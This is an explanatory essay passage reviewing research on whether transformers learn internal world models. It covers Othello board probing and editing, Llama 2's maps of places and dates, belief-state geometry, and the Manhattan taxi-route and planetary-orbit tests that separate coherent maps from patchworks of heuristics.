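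Accuracy isn't one of the criteria, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game. The definition covers only the current state, not the ability to work out what an action would change, and it allows a world model to operate for only some kinds of text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that such local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

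### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore directly shows which squares are occupied but not what colour each disc is now, since a disc may have flipped several times.

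In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the previous moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and the network received no rules and no picture of the board. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another copy learned from a much smaller set of championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

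To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree, and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with one extra layer was wrong on only 1.7% in the network trained on random games, but on at least 25% in an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that probes can also be accurate on a network with random weights, but the high error rate on the untrained network makes this a minor concern here.

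To test whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited it. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, Black would have nothing to trap in that row. The researchers adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They repeated this at several layers, because otherwise later layers picked up information about the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

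Editing the hidden states to represent a different board gave an average of 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The average was 0.06 in another 1,000 cases where no legal game could produce the edited board, so memorised games can't explain that result.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its direction after every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding one of these directions to the hidden states also changed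 the predicted moves as expected. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's colour and 0.02 after erasing a disc.

Othello networks are tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven models learned the layout of the board as well as the game, and that they learned very similar features. The study shows that the finding holds for other networks, but because these were also trained on Othello moves, it doesn't show that a model learns to track a board, or anything else, from ordinary text.

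### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in base models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 the names of almost 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the end of its name. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of people, creative works and news headlines.

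The table shows R², the share of the variation in positions or dates that the probe explains on names outside its training data. The last two columns are for the largest model, with a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year left out of the probe's training data. They give the proportion of other names that the probe placed closer to a name's correct position or date than it placed the name itself, so lower is better and guessing gives 0.5.

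| Names | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights | Proportion closer, block included | Proportion closer, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

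Larger models had more accurate maps, and probes with an extra layer did little better than linear ones.

Leaving out whole countries matters because a model might only represent which country a place is in. The probe could then learn the average latitude and longitude of each country from its own training data, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. Such a probe couldn't locate places in a new country. The probes did worse on countries left out of their training data, but far better than chance, and they usually put these countries in the right direction from the rest of the map without getting the distance right. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a century or a decade made almost no difference.

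They also found single neurons whose activity varied with place or date, and changed some of these neurons to check whether the model used them. They conjecture that these representations are part of a fuller model of the world that Llama 2 uses to make inferences, but say they haven't shown this.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that the map meets their first condition. Writers mention Paris with Lyon more often than with Osaka, so counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map. A model that did little more than compress those counts would pass the probe test. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier researchers had recovered locations from word counts, but only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. Llama 2's map is much better, though part of the improvement may come from training on far more text.

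How often two things appear together seems to affect whether a model represents their relation linearly. According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in two open models for common pairs, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The survey also lists a 2025 study of Llama 3 70B by Lei and Cooper, in which the chemical elements form a spiral that reflects the periodic table. A larger model may therefore have an orderly representation that a linear probe would not detect.

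### What a good predictor has to keep track of

All these studies start with a network and look for a representation that makes sense to people. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead calculated what information an ideal predictor would need about the source of a text, and then checked whether a trained transformer represented it.

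One of their examples is a source that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. At any moment it is in one of three states, depending on which of these is due next. A reader who starts in the middle of the text can't see the state but can infer it from the digits. If b(i) is the reader's probability that the source is in state i, then after seeing digit x the new probability of state j is

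b′(j) = Σ b(i)·P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where the sum covers every state i, P(x, j | i) is the chance that a source in state i writes x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the total probability that the reader gave to x.

Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees a 1. This rules out the state that writes the fixed 0. The state that writes the fixed 1 always produces this digit, so it contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The state that writes a random digit produces a 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The digit is therefore twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit. The table continues the calculation.

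| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is due | Fixed 1 is due | Random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "10" and after "01", the best prediction for the next digit is the same. But if that digit turns out to be 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in one case and 0 in the other. A reader who remembered only the prediction couldn't tell the two cases apart and would predict worse a step later. Good next-token prediction can therefore require keeping information that doesn't change the prediction for the next token.

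With three states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. For a more complicated three-state source, the points that an ideal reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from this source and fitted a linear map from its 64-number hidden states to the triangle. The mapped points formed the fractal, which became sharper as training went on and the loss fell. When they shuffled which text went with which point, the fitted points collapsed into the centre, so the method doesn't produce the fractal from just any data.

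For another source, an ideal reader could hold 36 distinct sets of probabilities, or beliefs, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between these beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The information about beliefs was spread across several layers, and much of it was missing from the last one, which only has to produce the next-token prediction.

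The theory doesn't guarantee this result, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens and might recompute what it needs. Finding such a representation after training is therefore informative. But the sources had three to five states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues didn't edit the representation to see whether the output changed. For natural language, they expect the ideal reader's beliefs to need more dimensions than a model's hidden states have. A real model would then have to compress those beliefs, and nobody has a theory of what it would leave out.

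The result adds some precision to Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the text. The ideal reader tracks the state of the source.

### How good predictions can hide a poor map

A model with perfect predictions would have to distinguish every state that matters for prediction. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If a model always gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one, it can produce exactly the sequences the rules allow.

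A model can make almost perfect predictions without representing the state of the world. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It fails only near the end of the game, when some columns are full.

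Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The random program in the disc game would fail the distinction test completely.

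### Taxi routes in Manhattan

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" and "east". The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides, and the streets from a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from the routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one from random routes.

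All three models did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. Linear probes could also usually identify the intersection the route had reached. The models did worse on the new tests, shown in the last two columns, where scores run from 0 to 1 and the real map would score 1.

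| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

To see what was wrong, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the routes each model generated. Some streets on these maps ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others joined distant corners and would have to pass over the buildings and roads in between. Occasional random errors can't account for this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model trained on random routes made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

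They then forced the models off course by sometimes replacing a chosen turn with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the model trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a legal route 66% of the time, down from 99%. With a 10% chance, it succeeded 6% of the time. The model trained on wandering routes succeeded 93% of the time even when they replaced half of its turns.

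A driver who always takes the shortest route is never in certain places while heading for certain destinations, so those situations don't appear in the training text. Saunshi and colleagues' result implies that the loss doesn't constrain what a model does in them. Wandering routes cover many more situations, and the model trained on them handled detours well, even though its reconstructed map also had impossible streets. The compression test is strict. It counts a disagreement whenever the model allows a continuation after one route but not after the other, with a cut-off of 1% probability per turn, so predictions of 0.9% and 1.1% would count as a disagreement. A poor score therefore doesn't always mean that a model will fail in use.

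The two Othello networks differed in the same way, although their scores on the older tests had looked similar. The network trained on random games did well on both newer tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as it was forced to make unusual moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tried the method on general language models, using puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues for each set. Its compression score was 0.21, and the highest among the eight models was 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

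### Othello as a collection of local rules

A network might choose legal moves without using a complete representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in the second half of the game, when the correct moves were often readable from an earlier layer than the correct board state. They suggest that the network may use simpler clues late in the game, such as whether the current player's own discs surround an empty square, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up.

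In 2024 a group led by the researcher jylin04 argued that an Othello network's internal computations amount to a "bag of heuristics", according to the summary in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). On this reading, the probe recovers a board because many narrow rules, each covering a few squares in particular circumstances, usually produce the same, correct answer. The network would have no general procedure for working out the board from the rules of the game.

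The editing experiments limit how much this reading can explain. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board in the second half of the game, the predictions still changed to match, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network evidently used the board alongside any shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept such a mixture and say that a world model may explain only part of what a network does. Both descriptions could also be fully correct, because a collection of narrow rules can produce the board and later layers can then use it. The difference matters in practice for unusual positions, where narrow rules are more likely to conflict.

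Vafa and colleagues also tested what a network learns when it moves to a new task. They assigned each Othello board a label of 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Othello training improved the scores of four other network designs, but it made all five designs worse at giving different boards different labels.

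The boards that the networks confused tended to have the same legal moves. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Othello networks to output the whole board. These boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. This fits the training objective, which rewards encoding the board only as far as it affects legal moves.

These results don't necessarily contradict the success of the network trained on random games, because the tests measure different things. A network can represent the board accurately and use that representation to predict moves, yet further training on a few examples can make it rely on an easier feature, such as the list of legal moves. The labelling test therefore shows what knowledge carries over to a new task, and is weaker evidence about how the network predicts moves.

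### Orbits without gravitation

The same study includes the best-known negative result, which concerns planets. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the fact that its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else, in which the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would arrive at this law.

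Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each planet's coordinates into tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. When they repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers, they got a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

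That comparison is uneven because the other model received the masses directly, while the transformer had very little chance to learn them from orbits. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. This difference can't fully explain the transformer's errors, because a model with the right rule for how force changes with distance should still have got the pattern of forces along a single orbit right.

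In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how coordinates are turned into tokens. The transformer starts with no information that coordinate bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from the data. In the published model, a linear probe recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances that the law of gravitation depends on.

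Researchers trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the models learned to correct their own errors. These models predicted simulated orbits better than models that used tokens. What the new models represented depended on how many earlier positions they received as input.

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
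|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the transformer fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did. With only two positions it can't do this well, and it calculates the force. The reason is visible in the equation for a small time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²

Two positions supply everything the network needs for its task except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network has to compute the acceleration, so finding it there is less surprising than finding a representation of the board in a network given only moves. The new models also minimised squared error instead of predicting tokens, so their results don't show that next-token prediction leads to Newton's law.

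The study weakens the conclusion that a network without Newton's law has only a patchwork. An ellipse is a compact and correct description of an orbit, and the models that used it made more accurate long-range predictions than those that calculated forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that the force-based models would do better in situations unlike the training data. A researcher could test this by adding a second sun, because Newton's law would still hold but the orbits would no longer be ellipses.

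All the tests that distinguish a compact model from a patchwork use situations that were rare in the network's training text, such as forced detours in a city or impossible boards in Othello. Accuracy on more familiar examples can't distinguish the two, because both would score well. A probe's accuracy can't either, since probes located the taxi models' routes more than 90% of the time.

### What a map implies about true statements

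A model could use an internal map when making a statement, but the map doesn't determine what the model will state. Llama 2's map doesn't show which Australian city is the capital, and it may be too coarse to place Canberra and Sydney correctly relative to each other. With an R² of 0.91, typical errors are about 30% as large as the spread of the places, or hundreds of kilometres on a world map.

The map also depends on the text rather than on the Earth itself. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, who recovered the geography of Middle-earth from the words of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model trained on fantasy novels could have a good map of a place that doesn't exist. Llama 2's map resembles the real world because most writers get the locations of cities right. If all writers made the same mistake about a city's location, the map would very probably repeat it.

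The Othello network's internal board comes closer to what Levinstein and Herrmann required of a representation. It carries information about the game, the network uses it, and it can be wrong. After researchers edit this board, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one, so its output depends on the representation even when the representation is wrong. No truth direction has passed an equally thorough test. But the board records only one game, and the network outputs only moves. A network trained on human games could have an accurate board and still predict a blunder, if that is what the players would do. Similarly, a language model with an accurate record of the facts might still continue a careless forum post with a falsehood.

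True answers don't require a coherent map either. The taxi model trained on shortest routes gave correct directions 97% of the time, even though its map of the city was impossible. Users would have no complaint about answers to questions like those in the training text. The lack of a coherent map matters in unfamiliar situations, such as when the usual street is closed, and language model users often can't tell whether their question is of a familiar kind.
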